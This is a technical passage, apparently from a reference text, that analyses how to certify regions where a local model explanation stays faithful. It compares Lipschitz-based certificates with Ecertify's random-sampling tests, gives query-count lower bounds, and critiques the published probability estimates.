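| 4 | 0.125: no | 0.086: yes |
| 5 | 0.063: yes | 0.1: yes |
| 6 | 0.094: yes | stopped |
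| 7 | 0.109: no | stopped |
| Result | 0.094 | 0.1 |

The stopping rule ends the search from zero after seven rounds and the search from the Lipschitz cube after five. The second search reaches exactly 0.1 only because the true half-width happens to be seven times the certified one. A fairer comparison is how soon each search bounds the answer between two half-widths that differ by a factor of 2, which happens in round 5 from zero and in round 3 from the Lipschitz cube.

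### How many rounds the head start saves

In this example, each failure halves the cube's half-width for the next round, and each success before the first failure doubles it. The search therefore needs roughly as many rounds to reach the right scale as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the first half-width tested and the true one. If the first half-width is wrong by a factor of 1,000, correcting it takes about 10 rounds.

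With 10,000 features, the true half-width of the sum is 0.0001. If the search starts from 0 and 1, even a perfect test would return no 14 times before its first yes, so a search limited to 10 rounds would return 0. If the search starts from the Lipschitz cube, it still takes five rounds, because the certified half-width is one seventh of the true one for any d.

This advantage disappears when the certificate is loose. For the model that returns one feature, the certified half-width at the size of an ImageNet photograph is about 0.0004, while the true one is 1. Starting from the certified value, ten successful doublings reach only 0.38. For the transformer whose Lipschitz bound was 10²⁶⁴, reaching a half-width near 1 would take almost 900 doublings. In such cases, a guess based on the spread of the data would probably be a better first half-width to test, though the lower half-width could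 still start at the certified value.

A search with fewer rounds does not always use fewer queries. Dhurandhar and colleagues offer three sampling strategies for the inner test. The simplest always uses its full budget, so at 1,000 queries per test the two searches above use 7,000 and 5,000 queries. The other two work in batches and stop at the first batch that contains a violation, so a test that finds a violation can use far fewer queries, while one that finds none still uses nearly the full budget.

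In the search from zero, two tests pass and five fail, while in the search from the Lipschitz cube, four pass and one fails. If each failed test uses a tenth of its budget, the search from zero takes about 2,500 queries and the search from the Lipschitz cube about 4,100. In this example, starting from the Lipschitz cube saves queries only if a failed test uses more than half its budget on average. Cubes that are far too wide contain many violations, so their tests are likely to end early.

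Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that a known Lipschitz constant can speed up the search, but they did not measure any of these savings, since none of their experiments starts from a Lipschitz cube. They could have tested the claim on their artificial model, whose slopes near the origin are known.

### Queries spared inside the starting cube

Starting from a certified cube also avoids querying inputs already known to satisfy the tolerance. Ecertify draws inputs from the larger cube and discards those inside the smaller one before querying the model. The query budget per test stays the same, but all of it is used on the shell between the two cubes.

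How much this matters depends on the share of the larger cube that the smaller one occupies. If the larger cube is twice as wide, that share is 2^(−d):

| Features | Share of the larger cube already certified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 |
| 23 | about 1 in 8.4 million |

With one feature, half of the random queries would fall in the inner cube, where they are not needed, so moving them to the shell doubles the density of queries there. With 10 features, only about 10 of 10,000 random queries would fall in the inner cube. With the 23 features of HELOC, the chance that even one of 10,000 would is about 0.1%. Skipping the inner cube therefore saves almost no queries unless there are very few features.

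Skipping the inner cube helps more towards the end of a search, when the two cubes are nearly the same size. In the last round from the Lipschitz start, the half-widths are 6/70 and 7/70, so the inner cube holds 21% of the outer cube's volume. With 23 features and the same ratio, it would hold 3%. By the last round, however, most of the inner cube comes from earlier tests rather than from the Lipschitz bound.

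### Alternating between testing and extending

Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the Lipschitz bound again later in the search. Once a test has accepted a cube, the certifier could use the bound to calculate how far beyond the cube the explanation must stay within the tolerance, extend the cube by that margin without queries, and then resume testing. They do not develop the idea, and they warn that errors may cascade because the test may have wrongly accepted the cube.

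The extension follows from the same inequality as the original certificate. Let m be the largest infidelity anywhere on the surface of an accepted cube of half-width w. An input in a slightly larger cube, of half-width w + s, is at most s√d from that surface, and the infidelity can grow by at most ‖α‖ + l per unit of distance. It therefore stays within the tolerance as long as

s ≤ (θ̄ − m) / ((‖α‖ + l)√d).

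The numerator is the slack, the part of the tolerance that the explanation has not used up at the surface. If the explanation is exact at x, then m = 0 there and the formula gives the original certified cube. If m equals the tolerance, no extension is possible.

A success in the test means only that no queried input exceeded the tolerance. The infidelity could still be just below that limit, so a success alone does not determine m. The published test finds the worst infidelity among its queries but does not return it after a success, so an implementation would have to return it too.

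For the sum of 10 features, the denominator is 17.5. In the cube of half-width 0.057, which the search accepted in its second round, the worst infidelity is 0.143. This leaves a slack of 0.107, so the half-width can grow by 0.006, to 0.063. Each extension closes one seventh of the remaining distance to the true half-width of 0.1. Starting from x, reaching 0.09 would take 15 extensions, each with a new measurement of m, while the search with a perfect test passed 0.09 in five rounds.

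Measuring m by sampling also introduces an error in the unsafe direction. The worst infidelity among the queried inputs can't exceed the true worst and is often lower, so the slack looks larger than it is. Suppose the worst infidelity found is always 60% of the true worst. The first extension, from x, is still correct because the infidelity there is known. Later extensions are too long, and the eleventh passes the true half-width of 0.1. The apparent slack at that point is still about 0.1, so the extensions continue and the half-width approaches 0.167. At a corner of a cube that size, the explanation is wrong by 0.42, against a tolerance of 0.25.

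With such a weak test, the ordinary loop would make a similar mistake and also accept cubes up to 0.167. But it would query each new shell, which gives another chance of finding a violation. An extension adds a shell without querying it, and the loop then treats that shell as part of the lower cube and skips it in every later test. The next extension starts from the shell's outer surface, so one underestimate can enlarge all the regions that follow.

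The certifier could leave room for an extension by testing with a stricter tolerance. If a perfect test uses 0.125 instead of 0.25, it accepts cubes up to a half-width of 0.05, and the guaranteed slack of 0.125 extends the largest of them to 0.057, whereas testing with the full tolerance would have reached a half-width of 0.1.

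## Combining the Lipschitz bound with queries to cover a larger region

Extending an accepted cube can go wrong because sampling only estimates the worst infidelity on its surface. At a single queried input there is nothing to estimate. If the infidelity at y is v, the slack there is θ̄ − v, and the same inequality as before certifies a cube around y of half-width

(θ̄ − v) / ((‖α‖ + l)√d).

An exact explanation has v = 0 at x, so the cube at x is the query-free cube. Each further query adds another small cube, and once the small cubes cover a larger cube, that larger cube has a sound certificate.

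This works well with one feature. For the model g(y) = y and the explanation with slope 0.75, the query-free radius is 1/7 and the true radius is 1. The infidelity at 0.25 is 0.0625, so a query there certifies everything from 0.143 to 0.357. If the certifier places each new query so that its interval just touches the previous one, each query closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 1. Seventeen queries, one at x and eight on each side, then certify a radius of 0.9. No finite number of queries can certify a radius of 1, because the slack falls to zero there.

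### Counting the cubes

For the model that sums its features, the true half-width is 1/d and the query-free half-width is 1/(7d). The slack at a queried point is at most the full tolerance, so each small cube is at most a seventh as wide as the target. Each cube therefore fills at most 7^(−d) of the target's volume, and covering the target takes at least 7^d cubes. That is 49 cubes for two features, about 280 million for 10, and about 3 × 10¹⁹ for the 23 features of HELOC. At a million queries per second, covering the target for HELOC would take more than 800,000 years. The actual number of cubes is higher, because the slack shrinks towards the corners where all the features move together.

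The query count is this high partly because the covering uses cubes. Each query certifies a ball, and with 23 features the ball has about two million times the volume of the cube inside it. Covering the target with balls could reduce the minimum to about 10¹³ queries, which is still too many to run.

### Why no choice of queries avoids the problem

In the worst case, a certifier can't do better by placing its queries differently or combining the answers in another way. A constant explanation gives a short proof of this.

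Suppose the explanation returns g(x) everywhere and the certifier knows the model's Lipschitz constant l_∞ for largest-coordinate distance. Without queries, it can certify a cube of half-width θ̄/l_∞. If a target cube is more than m times as wide as this one, where m is a whole number, and is divided into m^d equal cells, each cell's half-width s is larger than θ̄/l_∞.

Suppose the model returns g(x) for every query. With fewer than m^d queries, at least one cell has no query inside it. A second model could return g(x) everywhere outside that cell and rise above g(x) inside it at the rate l_∞, from zero at the cell's faces to a peak of height l_∞s at its centre, which exceeds θ̄. This second model satisfies the Lipschitz bound and gives the same answer to every query, but it violates the tolerance. A certifier that approves the target for the first model must therefore wrongly approve it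 for the second. Choosing queries one at a time makes no difference, as with the hidden dip in the lender's model.

Every sound certifier therefore needs at least m^d queries in this case, and m = 7 gives the same figures as before. The bound is close to what is achievable, because querying the centre of every cell is enough once the cells are no wider than the query-free cube.

If the certifier knows only a Euclidean constant, the bumps have round bases and fewer fit. With 23 features and a target seven times as wide as the cube inside the certified ball, the certifier then needs about 1.6 million queries by the same argument. This number is far below 10¹⁹, but it also grows exponentially with d.

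Huang and colleagues use a hidden bump in the same way for robot plans. They place the bump where the plan passes through a region with no observations, and prove that without a limit on the bump's height, any sound tube around the robot's path must be infinitely wide.

Choosing queries at random barely reduces the number needed. Suppose a certifier makes n random queries and must approve the constant model 99% of the time and any violating model at most 1% of the time. The chance that at least one query lands in a given cell, averaged over the m^d cells, is at most n/m^d. So for at least one position of the bump, the certifier approves the violating model with probability at least 0.99 − n/m^d. Keeping this probability to at most 0.01 requires n to be at least 98% of m^d. Random queries greatly reduce the number needed only if the user is willing to miss violations confined to a tiny share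 of the cube. Sampling methods offer this weaker guarantee.

### Querying where the bound is weakest

Some methods can do better than the worst case on favourable functions. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) study the search for a function's maximum, with a proof of how close the result is, in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*. The classic method, which Piyavskii and Shubert each published in 1972, applies directly to infidelity.

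The infidelity at any input is at most the infidelity at a queried input plus (‖α‖ + l) times the distance between them. The lowest of these bounds at each input forms an upper envelope, and the search next queries the input where the envelope is highest. It can stop once the envelope's maximum is within the tolerance, which certifies the cube, or once a query finds an infidelity above the tolerance, which rules out certification.

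In the one-feature example, this method certifies a radius of 0.9 with 25 queries, while even spacing would take 54. The method leaves gaps of up to 0.17 near x, where the explanation is accurate, and narrows them to 0.03 near the edge. The ideal placement takes 17 queries, but finding it requires knowing the infidelity in advance.

With many features, the envelope's highest point is itself hard to find. Bachoc and colleagues report that researchers believe the computing time grows as the number of queries raised to a power proportional to d. They add certificates to a faster algorithm called DOO, which divides the region into cells, queries their centres, and repeatedly splits the cell that could still contain the highest value. Its computing time grows only as n log n for n queries.

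Their main theorem concerns the number of queries. To find and certify the maximum of f to within ε, the best possible number is nearly proportional to the integral, over the whole region, of

1 / (max f − f(y) + ε)^d.

For an explanation, f is the infidelity. If the worst infidelity M is below the tolerance θ̄, certifying the cube requires an accuracy of θ̄ − M. Substituting this for ε turns the denominator into (θ̄ − f(y))^d, the slack at y raised to the power d. The volume of the small cube around y is proportional to the same quantity, so the integral counts these cubes.

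A clever search can use fewer cubes by choosing large ones where the explanation is accurate and small ones only where the slack is small. But the slack never exceeds θ̄, so certifying even a perfect explanation, with full slack everywhere, takes a number of cubes exponential in d. Finding the maximum is much easier than certifying it. Bachoc and colleagues point out that for a constant function, any single query finds the maximum, but certifying it takes about (L/ε)^d queries, where L is the known Lipschitz constant.

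The theorem describes how the count grows as ε shrinks for a fixed number of features, and it applies only to deterministic searches. It doesn't give usable counts for HELOC because its lower bound includes a factor below 10⁻⁴⁸ when d is 23. The cell-by-cell argument gives a number, but only for the worst case.

### When the constant is exact

The lower bound of Bachoc and colleagues does not apply when the known constant is exactly the function's own, because the hidden bump can only be added if the function is less steep than the known constant allows. With two or more features, they give an example in which the Piyavskii–Shubert method finishes after two queries. The function is L times the distance from the centre of a ball. Its values at the centre and on the surface differ by the most that L allows, so querying one point at each is enough to determine the maximum.

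The sum of features has the same property. Suppose the model remains a plain sum out to twice its true half-width, and the certifier knows that the model's Euclidean constant is exactly √d. The certifier queries two inputs, one with every feature 2/d above x and one with every feature 2/d below. The outputs differ by 4, the largest difference the constant allows over that distance, so the model must be almost linear between the two inputs. From these two outputs, the certifier can certify a half-width of 0.9/d for any number of features.

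If the owner states a constant twice as large, the reduction in queries disappears. The model could then be the sum plus a cone-shaped bump of slope √d. With 23 features, the target cube has 2²² corners at which an even number of features are at their upper limit. Any two of these corners differ in at least two features, so they are far enough apart for each to have its own bump, tall enough to break the tolerance. A sound certifier therefore needs at least 4.2 million queries, compared with two when the constant is exact.

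Bachoc and colleagues regard the exact case as a theoretical curiosity, because it is hard to imagine knowing the smallest constant of an otherwise unknown function. The case still gives an owner a reason to compute a tighter bound, which leaves less room for a bump between the queries as well as enlarging each small cube.

### An early use on neural networks

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) applied this kind of search to neural networks in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. Their tool, DeepGO, finds the lowest and highest output over a box of inputs, to within a chosen error. Since infidelity is also Lipschitz, the same search could certify an explanation.

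DeepGO reduces a search over many inputs to nested searches over one input each. For two inputs, an outer search tries values of the first, and for each value an inner search finds the best value of the second. Each search follows the Piyavskii–Shubert pattern. The errors only add up from level to level, but the numbers of queries multiply, so eight inputs would take 100 million queries if every one-dimensional search took 10.

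The running time depends on how many inputs vary rather than on how many neurons the network has. On six networks with two inputs, DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds on a laptop, while a rival tool needed almost 10 minutes for the deepest one. For handwritten digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, Ruan and colleagues let eight of the 196 pixels take any value. In one case, they proved that the network's confidence in the digit 0, originally 99.95%, could not fall below about 74% whatever values those eight pixels took.

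They also prove that the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that change. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* describes that number as the method's main restriction.

DeepGO can speed up the search by replacing the proved Lipschitz constant with the steepest slope observed so far, multiplied by a factor above 1. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) updates the constant in the same way. The estimate is certain to be large enough only in the limit of infinitely many queries, so a search that stops after finitely many does not give a sound certificate.

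### Certificate-Guided Pruning

*Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) presents a method that uses noisy queries to search for a function's maximum and keeps an explicit record of the regions it has ruled out. Repeated queries give a confidence interval at each queried input, and the Lipschitz bound extends the upper ends of these intervals into an upper envelope. The method discards every input where the envelope is below the highest lower end found so far, because the maximum is very unlikely to be there.

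For an explanation, the certifier would instead compare the envelope of the infidelity with θ̄. Any part the search discarded would then be certified, even if the search stopped early. But in high dimensions, little of the target would be certified. For the sum of 23 features, a million small cubes would cover less than a ten-trillionth of it.

The method can also learn the Lipschitz constant. It starts from a low estimate and doubles it whenever two observations differ by more than the estimate allows. In one test, it started with an estimate 100 times too small and, after seven doublings, ended at 1.3 times the true constant. Shihab and colleagues state that certificates are valid only after the last doubling, but a user cannot tell whether another doubling will follow.

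Their theorem states that the final estimate is at least the true constant, but the proof shows only that a valid estimate never triggers a doubling, not that an invalid one always does. For certificates that hold at all times, they advise starting from an estimate at or above the true constant.

The basic method becomes intractable above 15 dimensions. A variant for larger problems searches within several small "trust regions" around promising inputs, enlarging a region when it yields an improvement and shrinking it after repeated failures. Shihab and colleagues tested it in 36, 60 and 100 dimensions with 500 evaluations each. The gap between the maximum and the best value found was 7% to 10% smaller than with TuRBO, an established trust-region method that offers no certificates.

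Each certificate bounds the maximum only within its own trust region, and Shihab and colleagues say that the certificates do not guarantee a global optimum. Even within a small region, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with dimension. They estimate that covering a region of radius r in d dimensions with points η apart takes about (r/η)^d queries. If r/η is only 2, that is about 10³⁰ queries in 100 dimensions, so 500 evaluations can't cover a region much wider than the one around a single query. The good results in high dimensions are evidence that the method finds good inputs, which is easier than certifying a bound on the maximum.

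### Structure that removes the exponent

The lower bound applies when the certifier knows only the model's Lipschitz constant. Knowing more about the model's structure can make the number of queries manageable.

If the model uses only k of its d features, the certifier needs to cover only those k, and the minimum number of queries for the sum falls from 7^d to 7^k. With two relevant features, the minimum is 49, regardless of how many other features the table has. It might be possible to tell from the weights that the model ignores the other features, for example if a network's first layer multiplies them by zero, but queries alone cannot establish this. The same reduction applies to any model if the user will change only k features.

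An additive model, whose output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, is easier to certify even when every feature matters. Subtracting a linear explanation leaves another such sum, so the certifier can bound each feature's contribution by changing that feature alone, then add up the bounds. For the sum of features, each of these searches is a scaled copy of the one-feature example and takes 24 queries besides the shared one at x, provided the certifier has a Lipschitz constant for each feature. With 23 features, 553 queries certify 90% of the true half-width. The model must be exactly additive or have a proved limit on how far it departs from additivity.

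If all realistic applicants lie on a known surface with k < d dimensions, the certifier can cover the surface instead of the cube, and the number of queries grows exponentially with k rather than d. The certificate then applies only on the surface and close to it, since the bound on the infidelity rises by ‖α‖ + l per unit of distance from the nearest certified input. A few thousand past applicants may suggest such a surface, but they don't prove that the next applicant will be on it. If only a fixed list of applicants matters, the certifier can query each of them and needs no Lipschitz bound.

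## What random sampling can certify beyond the query-free region

A proof would need an enormous number of queries, so Ecertify gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. It queries random inputs in the shell between two cubes and accepts the larger cube if none of them violates the tolerance. This requires no Lipschitz bound, so it also works for boosted trees and other models whose output jumps. But the strength of the guarantee depends on how much of the shell violates the tolerance, which is unknown.

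### What a clean set of queries establishes

With the slopes given earlier, the lender's explanation is off by more than the tolerance of 0.1 only for applicants whose credit score is more than 0.2 above that of x. In a cube of half-width 0.25, these applicants take up 10% of the volume. A uniformly random query misses them with probability 0.9, so 50 queries all miss them with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. In a cube of half-width 0.202, they take up 0.5% of the volume, and 50 queries all miss them 78% of the time.

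Dhurandhar and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of a margin ε. Let F be the share of the sampled region where the fidelity is within ε of its lowest value anywhere in the cube. One query misses this part with probability 1 − F, and Q independent queries all miss it with probability

(1 − F)^Q ≤ exp(−QF).

If the cube breaks the threshold by at least ε, every input in this part is a violation. The test can then accept the cube only if all Q queries miss this part, which happens with probability at most exp(−QF). This bound is below 1% when QF is at least about 4.6.

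The certifier can still establish a weaker result without knowing F (the calculation is this reference's own). If more than 0.046% of a shell's volume violates the tolerance, 10,000 uniform queries will all miss the violating region less than 1% of the time. Allowing for ten tests in one search raises the threshold to 0.069%. So with 99% confidence, at most 0.069% of the accepted cube violates the tolerance, whatever the number of features.

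That percentage is a share of volume, and real applicants are not spread evenly over a cube. If most have similar records, a small violating part could contain many of them. It could also be where someone looking for a bad case would search.

### Three ways to place the queries

The uniform strategy spends the whole budget on independent random inputs from the shell.

With a budget of 1,000 queries, the incremental strategy has nine stages of at most 100 queries each. In the first stage, it picks two random centres and queries 50 inputs around each. In the second, it picks four new centres and queries 25 inputs around each, and it continues this way until each centre gets only one query.

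The adaptive strategy also picks random centres, but it drops the less promising ones. In its largest stage with the same budget, it starts with 16 centres and queries one input near each. It keeps the eight centres that gave the lowest fidelities and queries three more inputs near each. It then queries six more near each of the best four, and 12 more near each of the best two. A centre that lasts to the final round gets 22 queries in total.

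Dhurandhar and colleagues prove similar bounds for both strategies, with F replaced by the share of inputs around one centre that come within ε of the lowest fidelity. If a centre is close to the worst input, this share can be much larger than F. With 16 centres, the incremental bound uses six queries around the best centre and the adaptive bound uses 23. The adaptive bound assumes the best centre always survives the cuts.

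Both strategies search very close to their centres. Each feature of a query differs from the centre by a random amount with standard deviation equal to the shell's thickness divided by d. For the model that sums 100 features, this changes the output by less than 2% of the typical difference in output between two random centres. Neither strategy moves a centre to the worst input found so far, so neither can approach a violation step by step.

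### Results on the artificial model

The main experiment uses the sum-of-features model, with the same explanation and tolerance as before and a true half-width of 1/d. Dhurandhar and colleagues varied d from 1 to 10,000 and the budget per test from 10 to 10,000 queries, and averaged each result over 10 runs. For comparison, they also tested a version called ZO+, which uses an existing toolbox for gradient-free optimisation as the inner test. The table gives the average half-width with 10,000 queries per test, and the running time in seconds.

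| Features | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | ZO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.5 s) | 1 (0.4 s) | 1 (0.2 s) | 1 (1.6 s) |
| 10 | 0.1 (0.4 s) | 0.117 (0.6 s) | 0.1 (0.6 s) | 0.1 (15 s) |
| 100 | 0.01 (0.6 s) | 0.01 (1.7 s) | 0.01 (0.5 s) | 0.009 (56 s) |
| 1,000 | 0.001 (0.6 s) | 0.001 (14 s) | 0.0009 (5 s) | 0.001 (289 s) |
| 10,000 | 0.000089 (5 s) | 0.000091 (113 s) | 0.000094 (88 s) | 0.000093 (4,385 s) |

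Smaller budgets also gave reasonable widths. With 10,000 features and 10 queries per test, the uniform strategy's average width was 0.000063, while ZO+'s was 0.006, 60 times too wide. Dhurandhar and colleagues recommend the uniform strategy for up to about 100 features, the incremental one for about 1,000 and the adaptive one for about 10,000.

Individual certificates can be wrong even when their average is close to the true half-width. With 10 features and 10,000 queries, the uniform strategy's half-widths averaged 0.1, with a standard error of 0.016. For 10 runs, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.05, so some runs must have accepted cubes with half-widths above the true 0.1. The incremental strategy's average of 0.117 is itself too large, and the infidelity at the corners of a cube that size is 0.29.

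Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary from run to run and suggest averaging several runs or using more queries. Taking the smallest half-width would be more cautious than averaging, because one wide result can raise the average above the true value.

### Why the queries miss the corners

These widths are surprisingly accurate, because random queries almost never find the violations in this model. The infidelity is a quarter of the absolute value of the sum. In a cube of half-width 1/d, it reaches the tolerance only at two corners, where every feature has moved as far as possible in the same direction. At a random input, some features go up and others go down, so the changes mostly cancel. With 100 features, the sum is typically about 0.06 in absolute value, compared with 1 at the two corners. (These calculations are this reference's own.)

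To be within 0.01 of the lowest fidelity, an input needs a sum of at least 0.96 in absolute value. For up to 50 features, the share of the cube that qualifies is exactly

F = 2(0.02d)^d / d!,

and for 100 features the formula is still accurate enough.

| Features | F for ε = 0.01 | Chance that 10,000 uniform queries find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁴ |

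Leaving out an inner cube that the search has already accepted makes little difference with 10 or more features.

The test is also very unlikely to reject cubes that are clearly too wide. With 100 features, a cube twice as wide as the true one contains violations, but the chance that any of 10,000 uniform queries finds one is below one in a hundred billion. For the test to have an even chance of rejecting a cube, the cube must be about four times as wide as the true one with 100 features, and more than 40 times as wide with 10,000 features.

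### Whether the shrinking rule sets the width

If the queries cannot detect the boundary, the accurate widths must come from another part of the search. The most likely source is the rule that sets a cap after each violation. The cap is the smallest distance in any single feature that exceeds the lower half-width.

If the search starts with a cube of half-width 1 and there are 100 or more features, nearly every batch of queries in that cube contains a violation, and the smallest of its d distances averages about 1/(d + 1). Every later test passes because the cubes are so small that random queries find no violations. The half-width therefore grows towards the cap until the stopping rule ends the search. The result averages about 0.87/d, or 0.000087 for 10,000 features. The published averages for the three strategies with 10,000 queries are between 0.000089 and 0.000094.

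The spread between runs also fits, at least for the uniform strategy. A cap chosen this way has a standard deviation about equal to its average. With 100 features, the uniform strategy's average was 0.01, and its standard error of 0.003 implies a standard deviation of about 0.009 between runs.

Other results fit this explanation less well. The incremental and adaptive strategies had standard errors of only 0.001 in the same setting. With 10,000 features, the average half-width grows with every increase in the budget, for all three strategies and all three versions of the experiment. Independent random caps would be very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. The starting half-width is also unknown, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

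A small change to the experiment would test it. The true half-width of this model is

(1 − θ) / ((1 − s)d),

where s is the slope of the explanation. In all three published versions, s equals θ, so the answer is always 1/d, which is also what the shrinking rule would give. With a slope of 0.5 and θ still at 0.75, the true half-width would be 0.5/d. If the search still returned about 0.87/d, the shrinking rule would be setting the width, and the accepted cubes would be too wide.

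Doubling the starting half-width would be another check. A search that measures the model should return the same cube, but one that depends on the shrinking rule would return a cube about twice as wide.

### Results on photographs and tables

Dhurandhar and colleagues also ran the search on five inputs from each of four real datasets, with explanations from both LIME and SHAP. The true half-widths are unknown, so they judged the strategies by whether their results agreed. The three strategies and ZO+ reached roughly the same half-widths in most cases. The adaptive strategy was usually the fastest, because it found violations sooner. ZO+ was much slower, taking up to about 11 hours per run for LIME on ImageNet.

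For photographs, the half-widths reached about 0.000014 for LIME and 0.000008 for SHAP on ImageNet, and most were below 0.001 on CIFAR-10. If colour values run from 0 to 1, none of these cubes contains another image that a standard file could store.

The shrinking rule is in question here too, though this time it could make the regions far too small instead of too large. Dhurandhar and colleagues count an ImageNet photograph as 50,176 inputs and a CIFAR-10 one as 1,024, so 1/d is about 0.00002 and 0.001. A search starting at half-width 1 would return results of about this size if the first batch of queries contained a violation, and smaller ones if later batches did too. Agreement between the strategies doesn't rule out this problem, because they all shrink the region in the same way.

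The rule does not explain the results for tabular data in the same way. For one Arrhythmia record, LIME's half-widths were between 0.06 and 0.11, more than ten times 1/d. On HELOC some reached about 2, though how large that is in practice depends on the features' units. LIME's explanation failed at its own centre for one of the five Arrhythmia records and for one HELOC applicant.

The search also works for explanations that do not define a function. RISE explains an image classifier's prediction with a mask that gives each pixel an importance. To measure its fidelity at another image, Dhurandhar and colleagues apply the same mask to that image and compare the model's scores with and without the mask. For two CIFAR-10 photographs, the three strategies again reached similar half-widths, at most about 0.002.

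### How many applicants the regions cover

Finding a region can take more queries than computing the explanation. With up to 10 tests of 1,000 queries each, certifying one HELOC explanation takes up to 10,000 queries, twice LIME's default of 5,000 for computing one. At that maximum, computing and certifying an explanation takes 15,000 queries, as many as computing three new explanations. It then saves queries only if it is used for at least four applicants, including the one it was computed for.

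To measure the saving, Dhurandhar and colleagues picked an applicant at random, certified the explanation, removed every applicant it covered, and repeated until none were left. They needed roughly a tenth as many explanations as applicants. This result depends on the looser rule that checks only the top 60% of features. When the rule checked the top 80%, explanations covered almost no other applicants.

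An applicant who matches on only some features lies outside the cube, so no guarantee about the cube applies to them. The measured fidelities of the covered applicants averaged above the threshold, which is evidence that reusing explanations works on this dataset, but that evidence comes from checking those applicants rather than from the certificate. If almost nobody matches on at least 80% of the features, the full cubes must contain almost no one but the applicant at the centre.

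### The estimated probabilities

A certifier needs a value for F to calculate exp(−QF). Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities that the queries return. They use kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed value with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps to get a continuous distribution. They then calculate the share of this distribution that lies within 0.01 of the minimum fidelity.

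With 100 queries per test, the estimated lower bound on the probability of getting this close was about 0.46 for the uniform strategy, 0.77 for the incremental one and 0.97 for the adaptive one. With 1,000 or more queries, it was at least 0.98 for all three and usually 1.000. The values barely changed between 1 and 10,000 features. For one ImageNet photograph with a LIME explanation, the estimates for 100 queries were 0.48, 0.77 and 0.97, almost the same as for the artificial model.

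For uniform sampling, the exact calculation shows that these estimates are wrong when there are many features. With 100 features and 10,000 queries, the reported bound is 1.000, but the actual probability in a cube of the true width is about 3 × 10⁻¹²⁴.

The published widths also contradict the estimates. With 10 features and 10,000 queries, the incremental strategy accepted cubes with an average half-width of 0.117. The lowest fidelity in a cube that size is about 0.71, but the test accepts a cube only if every queried input has a fidelity of at least 0.75. The gap of about 0.04 is four times the margin that the search was estimated to meet with probability 1.000.

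The true minimum is unknown, so the estimate needs a substitute, such as the lowest fidelity observed. With 100 features, 10,000 uniform queries would typically find no fidelity below about 0.94, although the true minimum is 0.75. About 14 of those queries would fall within 0.01 of the lowest one, which makes QF about 14 and the bound almost exactly 1. The estimate measures how closely the queries cluster near the lowest value found, so it can be high even when that value is far above the true minimum.

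If the certifier counts queries instead of smoothing them, this substitute never gives a bound below 63%. The lowest observation is always within 0.01 of itself, so the estimated F is at least 1/Q, which makes the bound at least 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.63.

The other option is to use the threshold θ in place of the minimum. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe this as conservative, which is true only if the certificate is correct, meaning that the accepted cube meets the threshold. Otherwise, the true minimum is below θ and the estimate is too optimistic.

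They also report bounds based on the true minimum of the artificial model, which are almost identical to the others. The estimates are still inaccurate, because with the true minimum an accurate value of F for 100 features would be practically zero.

### Bounds from extreme-value theory

Dhurandhar and colleagues offer a second method that avoids estimating F. It comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. If the two lowest fidelities are very close together, the sample has probably come near the true minimum. With a gap of δ between them, the probability of being within ε of the minimum approaches

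(1 + δ/ε)^(−κ)

as the number of queries grows. The exponent κ describes how quickly the share of near-minimal inputs falls as ε shrinks, and Dhurandhar and colleagues set it to d/2.

The resulting bounds are much weaker. The table gives them for 10,000 queries and ε = 0.01. The incremental strategy in the table is a variant that draws queries independently, as the theory requires.

| Features | Uniform | Incremental variant |
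|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.317 | 0.645 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.558 |
| 1,000 | 0.109 | 0.484 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.515 |

Even these figures are too high for the artificial model. An exponent of d/2 suits a minimum in the interior of the region, where fidelity curves smoothly upward. Here the minimum is at a corner and fidelity changes linearly, so F is proportional to ε^d and the exponent should be d. Doubling the exponent squares every bound in the table, which reduces 0.558 to 0.31 and 0.083 to 0.007.

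The formula also holds only in the limit of many queries. With 100 features, uniform sampling would need about 10¹²⁷ queries on average to hit the region near a corner once. Until a query lands there, the gap between the two lowest observations contains no information about the corner.

### Getting F from what is known about the model

A Lipschitz bound can supply the missing F. (The derivation is this reference's own.) Let K be the sum ‖α‖₁ + l_∞, so that the infidelity changes by at most K per unit of largest-coordinate distance. Every input within ε/K of the worst one then has a fidelity within ε of the minimum. Even if the worst input is at a corner, this neighbourhood includes a small cube with sides of length ε/K, so in a cube of half-width w

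F ≥ (ε / (2wK))^d.

This holds when the certifier samples the whole cube uniformly and ε/K is no more than 2w. For the lender, ‖α‖₁ is 1.3 and the model's slopes give l_∞ = 1.3, so K is 2.6. With a half-width of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, F is at least 0.9%. After about 500 clean queries, the certifier can be 99% confident that the explanation's error does not exceed the tolerance by 0.05 or more anywhere in the cube. The query-free cube has a half-width of 0.038.

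With 23 features and the same value of ε/(2wK), random sampling needs about 10²⁴ queries. The number of queries still grows exponentially with the number of features, as it does for sound coverings, even when the user accepts a small chance of error. To avoid this growth, the user has to accept a guarantee about volume instead of one about the worst input.

Dhurandhar and colleagues show that when the pieces of a piecewise linear model are known, the distribution of fidelities is a mixture with one component per piece, weighted by the piece's share of the region. The highest and lowest differences between model and explanation on each piece can be found by solving two linear programs, which optimise a linear objective under linear constraints. Solving these for every piece in the cube gives the exact worst infidelity without sampling. This is difficult for neural networks because they can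 have an enormous number of pieces.

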